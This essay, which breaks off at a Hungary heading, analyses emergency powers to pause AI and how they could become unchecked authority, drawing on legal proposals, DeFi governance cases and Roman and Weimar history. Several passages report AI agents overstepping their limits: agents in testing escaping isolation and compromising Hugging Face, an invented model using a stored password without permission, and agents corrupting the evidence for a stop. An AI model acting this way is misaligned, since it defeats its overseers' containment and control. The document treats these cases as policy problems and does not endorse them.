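# Emergency Powers and AI Pauses: How the Power to Stop AI Could Become Unchecked Authority

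## What a pause mechanism is and what makes a power an emergency power

A pause mechanism is a rule or agreement that lets some person or body stop an AI activity for a time. The pause itself may be binding or voluntary and may cover training, internal use or public deployment, but whoever imposes it intends it to end. The law has long dealt with stopping dangerous things. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an 1893 American statute that required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. The pause mechanisms that cause the most dispute today are emergency powers. They let the person or body that holds them act first and go through the usual findings, notice and approval later, or never, so they can grow into unchecked authority.

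### What a pause can cover, and who can order one

The narrowest pause applies to a single training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed one in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, would begin in January instead of November (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026)).

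A pause can also restrict how a company uses a finished model internally. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a rule of this kind that Anthropic is trying out. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. A pause can also apply to a model that the public already uses, as in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

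The widest pauses stop a whole class of work. An open letter of March 2023 asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports a proposal from October 2026 for a pause of about ten years. Under this proposal, chip makers would produce only chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones.

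A company can pause its own work without asking anyone. An agency can order others to stop, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did in March 2019 when it grounded two Boeing 737 models by emergency order. A court can order a pause by injunction, a judge's order to do or stop doing something, and can also suspend a pause that an agency has ordered. Countries could agree to a pause by treaty.

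Ordering an AI system to stop does not guarantee that it will. Control over an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools with little supervision) is spread across the developer, cloud companies, deployers and users, and as Perez observes, halting it at one point may leave it running at another. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California officials acknowledge in the report on their plan for shutdown orders that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

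People in the debate choose with some care between "pausing" and the related term "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction, which could be done through a pause or a speed limit. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants one on AI research and development as soon as possible. Yet Anthropic's six-week delay is a pause by any ordinary definition, though a small and voluntary one. The disagreement is about the scope of a pause and who else stops, more than about the word itself.

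### How the question became practical in 2026

Most of this was hypothetical until 2026, when AI agents reached real systems without authorization. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists an earlier incident in May at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

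On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at launch according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a pause, but did not ask for a pause itself. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes these as tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and argued that companies must slow capability gains now so that risk prevention can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

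The government's June order was an export-control measure, and Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion with its own defenses, so neither stop, as Perez notes, rested on a law made for AI. Proposals for such a law have since multiplied. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. On 18 November the Governor of California recommended giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A day later three members of the House of Representatives released the outline of a SAFE AI Act, which also contains a targeted emergency authority, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* on the trade blog Bureau of AI.

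Amodei's November essay asks Congress for something similar. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it proposes that authorities be able to halt public release, training or internal use when a model poses unacceptable risks, provided they follow clear procedures. The difficult question is how far those procedures would still apply in an emergency.

### Triggering, lifting, restarting and resuming

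The word "pause" blurs four acts, and a law can handle one of them well and forget the others.

To trigger a pause is to start it, and the trigger is the event or finding that permits someone to do so. To lift a pause is to end it, whether by a decision or by letting it expire. To restart a pause is to impose it again after it has ended. Resumption is the return of the paused activity, all at once or in stages. Restarting a pause stops the work again, so "restart" and "resume" are nearly opposites here, although they are close to synonyms in everyday English.

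Anthropic's delay shows why the distinctions matter. The company triggered it alone. It says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). An extension would postpone the lifting of the delay, whereas starting the run in January and halting it again in February would be a restart, and one could reasonably ask whether the February stop needed fresh reasons. Tech Trenches, a personal blog hostile to the whole exercise, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. This objection concerns lifting, so it holds even if the trigger was sensible.

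Lifting a pause and resuming operation are also separate events. An agency may lift its order while the company keeps its model offline for another month or first restores it to only a few hundred customers. Drafters have paid the least attention to this last stage. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, and when operation may resume.

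### What makes a power an emergency power

An emergency power is authority to act outside the ordinary procedure because a danger is said to leave no time for it. It has three features: someone declares a danger, the declaration suspends a procedure that would otherwise be required first, and the holder of the power promises to return to normal once the danger has passed.

California's proposal has all three elements, at least as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes it. The declared danger is an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control over a model, backed by compelling evidence. The suspended procedure is prior review, because the order would take effect immediately and the developer could challenge it in court only while complying. The promised return is a duty to rescind the order when the imminent danger is over.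 CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. The legislature would have to enact the proposal for it to become law.

The first two features take effect on the day of the order, but the third is only a promise at that point. Chatham House, a London policy institute, wants governments to prepare contingency powers for an AI crisis but recognizes this problem. It recommends triggers defined in advance, temporary restrictions, judicial limits and strict transparency, and it warns against "a regime of exception that avoids democratic accountability".

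Several neighboring powers also stop things, and it is easy to take them for emergency powers.

Ordinary licensing requires a procedure to be completed before an activity begins. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar scheme, modeled on aviation. A qualified third party would test each frontier model for four named risks, and the government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The regulator would not need to declare an emergency to stop a release, because it would be following the usual procedure rather than suspending it.

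A product recall removes a defective product from the market. It can be fast, and the law in some fields allows emergency recalls. But a typical recall starts with a finding about a particular product and ends with a repair, refund or replacement, whereas a pause can stop a training run before it has produced a product.

A pause is meant to end and a permanent ban is not, but the distinction is not always clear in practice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports an open letter that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support. This is formally a pause because it states conditions for ending, but it would be a permanent ban in effect if those conditions were never met.

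One body can hold several of these powers. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* summarizes a proposed California initiative that would create a commission with authority to issue and revoke annual certifications, to delay a company's planned capability expansion after receiving notice of it, and to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. The certification is a license, and the delay is a pause by ordinary procedure, available in limited circumstances and on fixed timelines. Only the emergency orders are an emergency power. A commission frustrated by the timelines would be tempted to issue emergency orders when it should use certification or delay instead.

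### One case by two routes

Larkfield is an invented company whose model, Lark 3, writes and runs software for several thousand businesses. One Monday, an outside evaluator tells the national AI agency that in two of forty test runs, Lark 3 found a stored password, used it without permission and tried to reach a server outside the test.

Under the ordinary route, the agency first checks whether this is true. It gets the logs from Larkfield and has a second team repeat the test. On day 9 it writes down its findings (what the model did, how often, what harm could follow) and sends them to Larkfield with notice of what it proposes to do. Larkfield has ten days to reply. It answers that the behavior appears only when customers give the model one particular tool. So on day 19 the agency tries a milder measure and orders Larkfield to switch that tool off. On day 33 the evaluator sees the same behavior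 by another path. The agency now wants a full stop, which requires approval from a second body, in this case an independent panel. On day 38 the panel approves a sixty-day stop, with written conditions for lifting it. Lark 3 goes offline, and Larkfield can still ask a court to review the order.

The intermediate steps between the evaluator's message and the full stop are findings, notice, a chance to reply, milder measures, and approval by a second body. The court's review after the stop also counts as an intermediate step.

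An emergency bypass is a rule that lets the authority skip or postpone those steps by declaring an emergency. Under such a rule, the agency's director reads the message on Monday afternoon, declares an imminent danger and orders Lark 3 offline by eight that evening. She issues the order before anyone has repeated the test or tried switching off the tool, and before the panel has met. Larkfield learns of the allegation from the order. A carefully drafted bypass requires the director to complete the steps within days, while the model stays offline, but a careless one lets her decide whether to complete them at all.

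Which route was better depends on facts that nobody knows on Monday evening, and the order reads the same whatever those facts are. If Lark 3 is already using customers' passwords to spread, 38 days is far too long to wait. If the evaluator's test setup was faulty, bypassing the ordinary route has taken working software away from thousands of businesses for nothing, and the ordinary route would probably have exposed the fault by day 9. It is also possible that the director has wanted Larkfield out of the market since its founder criticized her in public, and that the evaluator's message gave her an excuse. The emergency is then a pretext, a stated danger that is not the real reason for using the power.

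### Failing to stop, and stopping wrongly

A pause mechanism's design has to balance the risk of failing to stop a dangerous system against the risk of stopping a system wrongly, either by mistake or for another purpose.

Perez finds both in one of the simplest stopping devices, the red button beside an escalator. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and none pressed the marked button. An employee finally stopped the machine, and McCluskey died ten days later. Everyone present had the authority to stop the escalator, and no one needed expertise to see the danger. But anyone can also press the button without cause, and an abrupt stop can itself injure riders.

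There is some evidence on how often the first error may occur with AI. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that he retained, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop was possible but did not happen, those involving fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene, while those involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. These figures do not show that a stop would have been right in four cases out of five, since many of the harms were small or already over. They also provide almost no evidence about the second error, because a database of harms would not normally include a model that an agency switched off without good reason.

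If the quality of the evidence stays fixed, making a pause easier to trigger reduces the risk of failing to stop a dangerous system but increases the risk of stopping a harmless one. Better evidence can reduce both risks, which is one reason Perez wants supervisors and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to it. The usual argument for accepting more mistaken pauses is that an authority can always undo them, while failing to stop a dangerous system may be irreversible. But someone has to make the authority lift a mistaken pause, which is hard because the mistake is difficult to prove. When an agency fails to stop a system that goes on to do damage, the damage is visible. When it stops a harmless one, it can claim that it prevented a disaster, and nobody can test that claim by rerunning the same weeks with the model switched on.

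## What is lost when an emergency rule skips the intermediate steps

By skipping the intermediate steps, the director in the Larkfield example took Lark 3 offline 38 days sooner. Whether this was a good trade depends on what the steps were worth. The argument that they are worth a great deal, and that a rule for skipping them invites abuse, has five premises:

1. Each intermediate step does a job: it tests the evidence, warns the target, brings in a second judgment, tries a milder measure or leaves a record.
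2. An emergency bypass removes these checks on the word of the party that wants to act.
3. Outsiders often cannot tell a real emergency from a pretext in time.
4. The existence of a bypass therefore attracts people who have a pretext and no emergency.
5. Some uses of a bypass do permanent damage.

If all five premises hold, a bypass that skips the intermediate steps is open to abuse, and that abuse can do more harm than the delay would have. But the premise that people will use pretexts to invoke a bypass has the least evidence, and the premise about the value of the steps faces the most serious objection.

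### What the steps do, and how long they take

A second test can expose a faulty setup, and notice lets the company supply facts that only it knows. The panel brings in people who have no quarrel with Larkfield's founder, and the written findings give a court something to check the order against. The steps also depend on one another. Without the notice, the agency never learns which tool to switch off, so it can't take the milder measure of disabling that tool alone.

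Intermediate steps are useful in genuine emergencies too. Perez points out that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the very release the operators want to prevent, so they have to shut the process down in a fixed order. An AI agent that loses access halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave the hospital worse off than if the agent had finished.

But the intermediate steps take time, and a finding that arrives on day 9 is useless if the damage was complete on day 2. Perez thinks existing law is especially weak against catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to build a record. He adds that a capable AI agent can corrupt the evidence on which a decision to stop depends. If so, the evidence may get worse while an agency waits for it to improve.

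Some of the best figures on how long the intermediate steps take come from cryptocurrency. Decentralized finance protocols are financial programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) and hold their users' money without a bank. Thieves attack them often, and many have built-in emergency stops. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) verified the timing of 52 uses of such powers. The median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes when a fixed set of key-holders could act, about 60 to 90 minutes when a designated council had to act, and days to weeks when the whole community had to vote.

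A council's judgment added perhaps an hour, while full public deliberation added days. The councils also had a higher rate of successful containment than the key-holders, 54.4 percent against 38.0, which suggests that speed is not all that matters. These comparisons are rough because only nine of the cases involved councils and five involved votes, and the groups faced different incidents. Still, they suggest that only some of the intermediate steps take too long.

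The same data offer some support for trying a milder measure. Interventions aimed at particular accounts or features took a median of 90 minutes to contain the problem, compared with 114 minutes for those that halted a whole protocol or network, and they contained it at least as well. The narrow cases may have been easier, though, and a quick, narrow stop can still fail. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours, but 78.5 percent of the money still got away through an address the freeze did not cover.

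There is also evidence for the objection. In March 2023 thieves drained $197 million from Euler Finance, a protocol in which nobody had an immediate power to intervene. In November 2025 an attack on Balancer, another protocol, succeeded in older pools of money, where the power to pause had expired, but the team contained the loss in newer pools by using the power while it was still in force. Elem and Talmon also find that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80 percent of the losses that an emergency stop might have addressed. Most of the value of an emergency power therefore lies in a few catastrophes, when nobody wants to wait for a vote.

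Skipping steps saves only the time those steps would have taken, however, and the slow part is often noticing that something is wrong. The 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin Bridge went undetected for six days. Emergency authority would not have shortened that delay or OpenAI's four-day delay in tracing the Hugging Face intrusion.

The objection therefore defeats any rule that makes an agency complete a month of procedure before acting against a system that does its damage in hours. It is much weaker against a step that takes an hour, and it doesn't justify skipping a step that the agency could complete afterwards.

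### Acting on one's own word

A legislature could let an official skip notice and milder measures but still require a second official to agree, so that the first does not certify the emergency alone. But many safeguards only look like outside checks. California's requirement of compelling evidence, for instance, does little on the day of the order if the official who wants to issue it also decides what counts as compelling. In June 2026 the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding with the order that took Anthropic's two models offline.

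Declaring an emergency can also give an official powers beyond stopping AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, observes that legislators wrote many state emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. These statutes often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A declaration under them may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property, whether or not the danger requires these measures.

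The intermediate steps matter even if most officials act in good faith and the person holding the emergency power usually knows the most. An honest director with a faulty test report issues the same order as a dishonest one with a pretext, and the skipped steps would have caught the mistake as readily as the pretext. Honest error may well be more common.

### Telling an emergency from a pretext

Outsiders can sometimes see for themselves that a danger is real, as when aircraft have crashed or money is leaving accounts. The evidence about an AI model is more often a set of test logs that only the developer, the evaluator and the agency can read. The agency may have good security reasons for not publishing them, but someone acting on a pretext will give the same reasons.

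Public records do not always solve this. Elem and Talmon describe a dispute between VeChain, a blockchain, and Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that had classed it as having hidden powers to freeze funds. VeChain answered that its validators (the operators who process transactions) enforce a blocklist under authority the community voted to give them in 2019. The two sides disagreed about who held the power, which is a simpler question than whether someone had used it honestly.

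Widespread fear makes it easier to persuade outsiders that there is an emergency. The Cato Institute reports a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought it significantly or moderately likely. It worries that such fears will normalize emergency powers before any emergency occurs. People who already expect a catastrophe will ask few questions of an official who announces one. Even if their fears are reasonable, public acceptance of a declaration is poor evidence that the declaration is true.

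Reporters, courts or former employees may expose a pretext for a pause within a month. If the pause has done little harm by then, it matters less that nobody could detect the pretext on the first evening.

### Why a bypass might attract pretexts

Skipping the intermediate steps helps officials with weak cases more than those with strong ones. Suppose one agency director has strong evidence against a model and another has only a grudge. Under the ordinary process, the first loses time but probably gets her order, while the second probably fails when another team repeats the test. A bypass saves the first director some weeks, but it also lets the second succeed. It might also lead officials to declare more emergencies on a pretext, though it wouldn't change the number of genuine ones.

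Some designers have taken this seriously enough to give up emergency powers. MakerDAO, a large lending protocol now called Sky, built a last-resort module that could shut down the whole system and return users' collateral, but later retired it. Elem and Talmon treat this as an example of how hard such mechanisms are to maintain, partly because someone might trigger them maliciously and partly because unwinding everything takes enormous coordination. The team at another protocol, StakeWise, used an emergency power to recover $20.7 million and then started a vote on renouncing that power.

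Neither case shows how often pretexts occur. Data on blockchain interventions come mostly from responses to actual attacks, so they cannot be used to estimate that rate, and nobody has an estimate for AI. Some pressures also discourage misuse, since an official who shuts down a popular model without cause risks her career, and people in authority often hesitate to use emergency powers even when they should. The history of state emergency powers is also relevant, but for AI pauses the premise is only a plausible prediction about incentives.

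### Which uses are permanent

Lifting a mistaken pause undoes some of its effects. A training run that starts in March instead of January, for example, produces much the same model. Other effects last after the pause is lifted. If Lark 3 is offline for sixty days, some of its several thousand customers will switch to a competitor and not come back, and a small company may run out of money before a court hears its case. An official who uses a pause to keep a critic's model offline until after an election has achieved that goal even if a judge later rules the pause unlawful.

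The premise is easy to accept because it is only that *some* uses are permanent. It is not by itself a reason for caution about emergency powers, because failing to stop a dangerous system can also be permanent, and on a larger scale. Comparing the two requires some numbers.

### The trade-off in numbers

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and the point is to see which of them matter.

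Let *p* be the chance that a declared emergency is real. Let *L* be the loss that the authority avoids by acting at once instead of after the steps. Let *A* be the harm that a pretextual use does, and *q* the share of such uses that the steps would catch. With probability *p* the bypass saves *L*. With probability 1 − *p* there is no emergency, and the bypass lets through the share *q* that the steps would have stopped, at a cost of *A* each. Uses that the steps would have missed anyway cost the same under both rules, so they drop out. The bypass therefore pays only if

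*pL* > (1 − *p*)*qA*.

If *L* = 100, *A* = 50 and *q* = 0.8, then *qA* = 40 and the two sides are equal when *p* = 40/140, or about 0.29. If half of all declared emergencies are real, the bypass saves 50 and loses 20, so it is worth having. If only one in five is real, it saves 20 and loses 32, and the public would be better off without it.

The break-even point depends on each of the other quantities. If the steps catch only one pretext in ten, it falls to about 0.05, so anyone who defends the steps has to show that they work. If *L* is 10,000 instead of 100, it falls to 0.004, and a declaration that is almost certainly false would still justify immediate action. This is the strongest form of the objection from fatal delay, and people who think an AI system might kill everyone will find it natural. But the holder supplies the estimate of *L*, and a high enough estimate justifies any order.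 This gives a holder with a pretext a reason to describe the danger as unlimited.

*L* also depends on how slow the ordinary procedure is. In a related model by Elem and Talmon, the loss from an attack is the damage per unit of time multiplied by the time taken to contain the attack. If a system does 4 units of damage a day and the steps take 25 days, acting at once saves 100 units. If the steps take 5 days, it saves only 20, and the break-even *p* rises from 0.29 to 0.67. A legislature can therefore weaken the case for a bypass by making the ordinary procedure faster.

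The share of declared emergencies that are real, *p*, can fall if the bypass attracts pretexts. Suppose an agency declares ten emergencies over some period and five are real. The bypass is clearly worthwhile. If word spreads that nobody checks, and ten baseless declarations follow, *p* drops to 0.25 and the bypass is no longer worthwhile, even though there are as many real emergencies as before.

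The model omits at least two things. First, the steps may sometimes reject a genuine emergency, and the more they do, the more the bypass is worth compared with the estimate here. Second, a power to intervene causes a loss of trust even in years when nobody uses it, which Elem and Talmon call the standing cost of centralization. They warn that such a cost is a tool for structured thinking and that designers cannot observe it with much confidence. The same is true of *p*, *A* and *q*.

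### Postponing the steps instead of dropping them

The two options so far are to complete the steps before the stop or never to complete them. A third is to stop first and complete them afterward, which keeps all of *L* because the stop still happens on Monday evening.

A review soon after the pause begins can also prevent most of the added harm. Suppose that the harm of a pretextual pause builds up evenly over 100 days, and that a review on day 5 catches the same pretexts that an earlier review would have caught. Each pause ended by the review then does 5 percent of the harm it would otherwise have done. At *p* = 0.2, the added harm falls from 32 to 1.6.

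| Chance that the emergency is real (*p*) | Saved by acting at once | Added cost if the steps never happen | Added cost if review comes on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 39.2 | 1.96 |

If the intermediate steps are postponed rather than skipped, bypassing them at first is worthwhile even if only one declaration in fifty is real. The objection that delay can be fatal is therefore largely compatible with the argument for the intermediate steps. The Cato Institute makes the same point without the arithmetic. None of its proposed checks, including one that ends a declaration unless the legislature ratifies it, would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours of a genuine crisis.

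A case from May 2025 had roughly this structure. According to Elem and Talmon, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, a protocol on the Sui blockchain. Validators immediately froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from two of the thieves' addresses. Cetus then asked the community to vote on recovering the frozen money, and 90.9 percent of the voting stake approved. The vote did not review the freeze itself, which the validators could have ended by processing transactions again. But taking the money out of the frozen accounts would have been much harder to reverse, and that step waited for a second decision.

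If the review never happens, the added cost at *p* = 0.2 is 32 again, even if the statute requires one. If the review happens in only half of the cases that need it, or if reviewers defer to the holder in half of the cases they should overturn, the added cost is 16.8. Reviewers may well defer, since by day 5 the model is already offline and a reviewer who restores it will get the blame for whatever it does next.

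It also fails if the holder can disable the review, for example by withholding the logs, leaving seats on the panel empty or declaring a fresh emergency on day 4. This is worse than an ordinary risk of failure because a director acting on a pretext has much more reason to obstruct the panel than an honest one. The important measure is how often the review takes place when the holder wants to prevent it, because a review that takes place 90 percent of the time overall could still be missing from most of the cases for which the legislature wanted it.

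The rescue fails if the harm is done at once. If half of the harm falls on the first day, the result is 16.8 again, and if all of it does, the result is 32, however prompt and independent the review. Elem and Talmon assume something close to this in their model. They count the disruption from an emergency stop as a one-time shock, reasoning that a three-hour pause is not three times as destructive as a one-hour pause. This seems right for a payment system. For an AI model offline for weeks, a shock on the first day followed by a steady loss of customers is more likely. If the emergency power lets its holder take or publish something instead of merely stopping it, the assumption that harm builds up evenly is wrong.

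### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk was a protocol that issued a digital currency intended to stay at one dollar. Its users governed it by voting in proportion to their stake. According to the course provider Cyfrin Updraft, an approved proposal normally had to wait seven days before it took effect, so that nobody could rush through a change without proper thought. There was also an emergency route, which required a 24-hour wait after a proposal was submitted and about two-thirds of the votes (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Security and Liquidity*).

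On 17 April 2022 an attacker used that route to empty the protocol. According to *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), the attacker took out a loan of about $1 billion, repaid within the same transaction. The loan briefly gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, and the emergency route let the attacker act on it immediately. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the attacker's share of the votes at more than 78 percent. *SoK* estimates the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The development team's own statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), counts about $77 million of users' assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens, which probably explains most of the difference between the damage and the profit.

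The emergency route did not check whether anything urgent was happening. CertiK lists the four checks it performed: whether voting on the proposal had started and nobody had yet carried it out, whether 24 hours had passed, whether the proposal was still active, and whether it had enough votes. The designers had in effect replaced time for reflection with a large majority, but a person could rent the votes needed to reach that majority.

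The notice period did not help either. Anyone could have objected during the 24 hours, but *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports that the proposal was disguised as a donation to Ukraine. Wango and colleagues add that the community could not inspect the decisive code during the wait. A notice gives no warning if it hides the substance of the action, and the same would be true if an agency told Larkfield that an order was coming but not what the evaluator had found.

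Beanstalk's project leads blamed the vote count rather than the emergency route. In a summary that The Paypers quotes, they wrote that the protocol had no way of counting votes that could resist this kind of loan. A count that ignored borrowed votes would indeed have stopped the attack on either route. But skipping the wait also mattered, because the loan lasted for a single transaction and the attacker needed the vote and its execution to happen together. If the seven-day wait worked as Cyfrin Updraft describes, it would have separated them by a week. The borrowed votes would have gone back to the lender long before execution, and everyone would have had time to see what had passed and a chance to catch the problem.

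The ordinary route gives users a chance to stop a takeover but does not guarantee that they will. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two attempts to take over Indexed Finance, another protocol, by this route in November 2023. In the first, the attacker bought votes and proposed to give himself control. One of the founders called on users to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it during the voting period. Six days later someone else tried with more votes, and this time the users did not have enough to stop him. They escaped only because they had already proposed locking the money away forever. No one wanted that, and the attacker settled for about $10,000. The researchers credit luck and unorthodox proposals. In terms of the model, *q* was well above zero and well below one.

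The harm at Beanstalk was immediate, so a later review could not have saved anything. The team could only appeal to the thief, and Fortune (2022) reports that it offered to let the thief keep 10 percent of the money as a reward for returning the rest. More than three months later the protocol was still paused, and Beanstalk Farms' *BIP-21 Proposal Announcement* (2022) gave 6 August as the restart date if the users agreed.

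The Beanstalk theft has limited relevance to AI pauses because the protocol's emergency route allowed any change, including sending its money to a stranger. A power that could only stop things would have been useless to this attacker. The team used such a power after the theft, when it shut off voting and paused the protocol without waiting for anyone's approval, and nothing in the record suggests that this was a mistake. Beanstalk's emergency route is closer to emergency statutes that authorize much more than a stop, or to a pause order that also requires a company to hand over its model.

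The redesign that followed kept an emergency route. Under Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022), proposals would normally stay open for seven days, but a two-thirds majority could still pass one after 24 hours. A vote no longer took effect until at least five members of a group of human signers approved it. The signers would check that each proposal did what it claimed, and they could disregard a vote that someone had captured with borrowed money. In an emergency they could pause the protocol without a vote, provided that they notified the public and then promptly reported which powers they had used, why, and what the community now had to decide. This design restores a second judgment and leaves the full record until after the emergency action. It also gives a new group the power to bypass a vote, since the signers could make minor emergency fixes to the code on their own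 as well. They were anonymous even to one another, and only the founders who chose them and the founders' lawyer would know their names. Beanstalk Farms acknowledged that the signers might conspire. Its safeguard was a sealed list of names, which the lawyer would release if the founders could not.

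## What the record of emergency powers shows about abuse

Nobody can yet measure how often the holder of an AI pause power would invent an emergency, because almost nobody has held such a power. Governments have been declaring other emergencies for some 2,500 years. About nine in ten national constitutions now include rules for doing so, and *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) counts at least 137 countries that declared one or more emergencies between 1985 and 2014. The drafters of these powers usually meant them to be temporary. No good figure exists for how many outlived their purpose, but historians know a good deal about how some did.

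### Rome: limits that held until someone had an army

The Roman Republic divided its highest office between two consuls, each of whom could block the other. In a crisis, one consul could name a dictator who outranked both, usually on the Senate's advice. By custom, the consul did not name himself. The dictator had a stated task and left office when he finished it, or after six months at the latest.

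As far as anyone can tell, Roman dictators almost always gave up power on time. Rome appointed dozens of them between about 500 and 202 BC, many for routine jobs such as holding an election while the consuls were away with the army, and the tradition records hardly any who tried to stay on. Roman historians wrote about the early cases centuries later and liked stories with a moral, such as the famous one about Cincinnatus, who supposedly won a war and returned to his farm in about two weeks. But the better-documented cases of the third century BC follow the same pattern. This record is hard to reconcile with the view of some legal theorists that law never really binds an executive in a crisis.

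Rome then went 120 years without a dictator. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after winning a civil war in which both consuls died. The Senate had appointed a caretaker to hold elections, but Sulla wrote to him suggesting a dictatorship instead. The caretaker proposed a law, which the assembly passed, making Sulla dictator with no time limit so that he could write laws and restore the state. The law also ratified everything Sulla had already done. His soldiers had taken the city before the vote. He posted lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward.

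Sulla resigned as dictator within three years, but the precedent he set remained. Julius Caesar became dictator in 49 BC for eleven days, to hold elections. He took the title again the next year, then for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks of the last appointment.

Sulla and Caesar kept the title of dictator but dropped the two rules that had made the office safe, the short term and the appointment by someone else. Their cases suggest that a time limit needs somebody able to enforce it, and that a respected title is useful to a man who intends to ignore its terms. They are poor evidence that emergency powers turn decent officials into tyrants, because each man already had an army and did not get his power from the dictatorship.

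### Weimar: a president who could dismiss his reviewers

Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919 let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public security and order. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty and free speech. He had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, immediately, and revoke any measure if it demanded he do so. On paper, the president could act first and the Reichstag could review his actions afterward, an arrangement that looks very attractive in calculations of the harm from delay.

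Friedrich Ebert, the Weimar Republic's first president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times before his death in 1925. At first he used it mostly against armed uprisings, then increasingly for economic measures during the hyperinflation of 1923. The republic survived, and a defender of Article 48 can fairly say it helped. But Ebert's use of it also accustomed ministers and judges to the idea that an economic problem could count as a danger to public order.

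Germany's parliamentary review of emergency decrees failed in July 1930. The Reichstag rejected Chancellor Brüning's financial program, and President Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree. When the Reichstag used its constitutional power to revoke the decree, Hindenburg dissolved it the same day under a different article. He reissued the measures about a week later, when no parliament was sitting to revoke them. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. By 1932 emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary statutes by more than ten to one.

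On 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, fire destroyed the Reichstag building. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree, presented as a defense against Communist violence, that suspended "until further notice" all seven rights that Article 48 allowed him to suspend. Police arrested thousands of the government's opponents over the following weeks. The decree remained in force until 1945.

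Hitler's cabinet used a real fire at the Reichstag to claim that an uprising was beginning, when none was. It also needed no new legal theory, because fourteen years of practice had supplied one. For anyone designing a review, though, the most important events happened in 1930, when the Reichstag used its right to overrule the president. That right proved worthless because another article of the constitution let the president dissolve the Reichstag.

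### Hungary: one emergency after another

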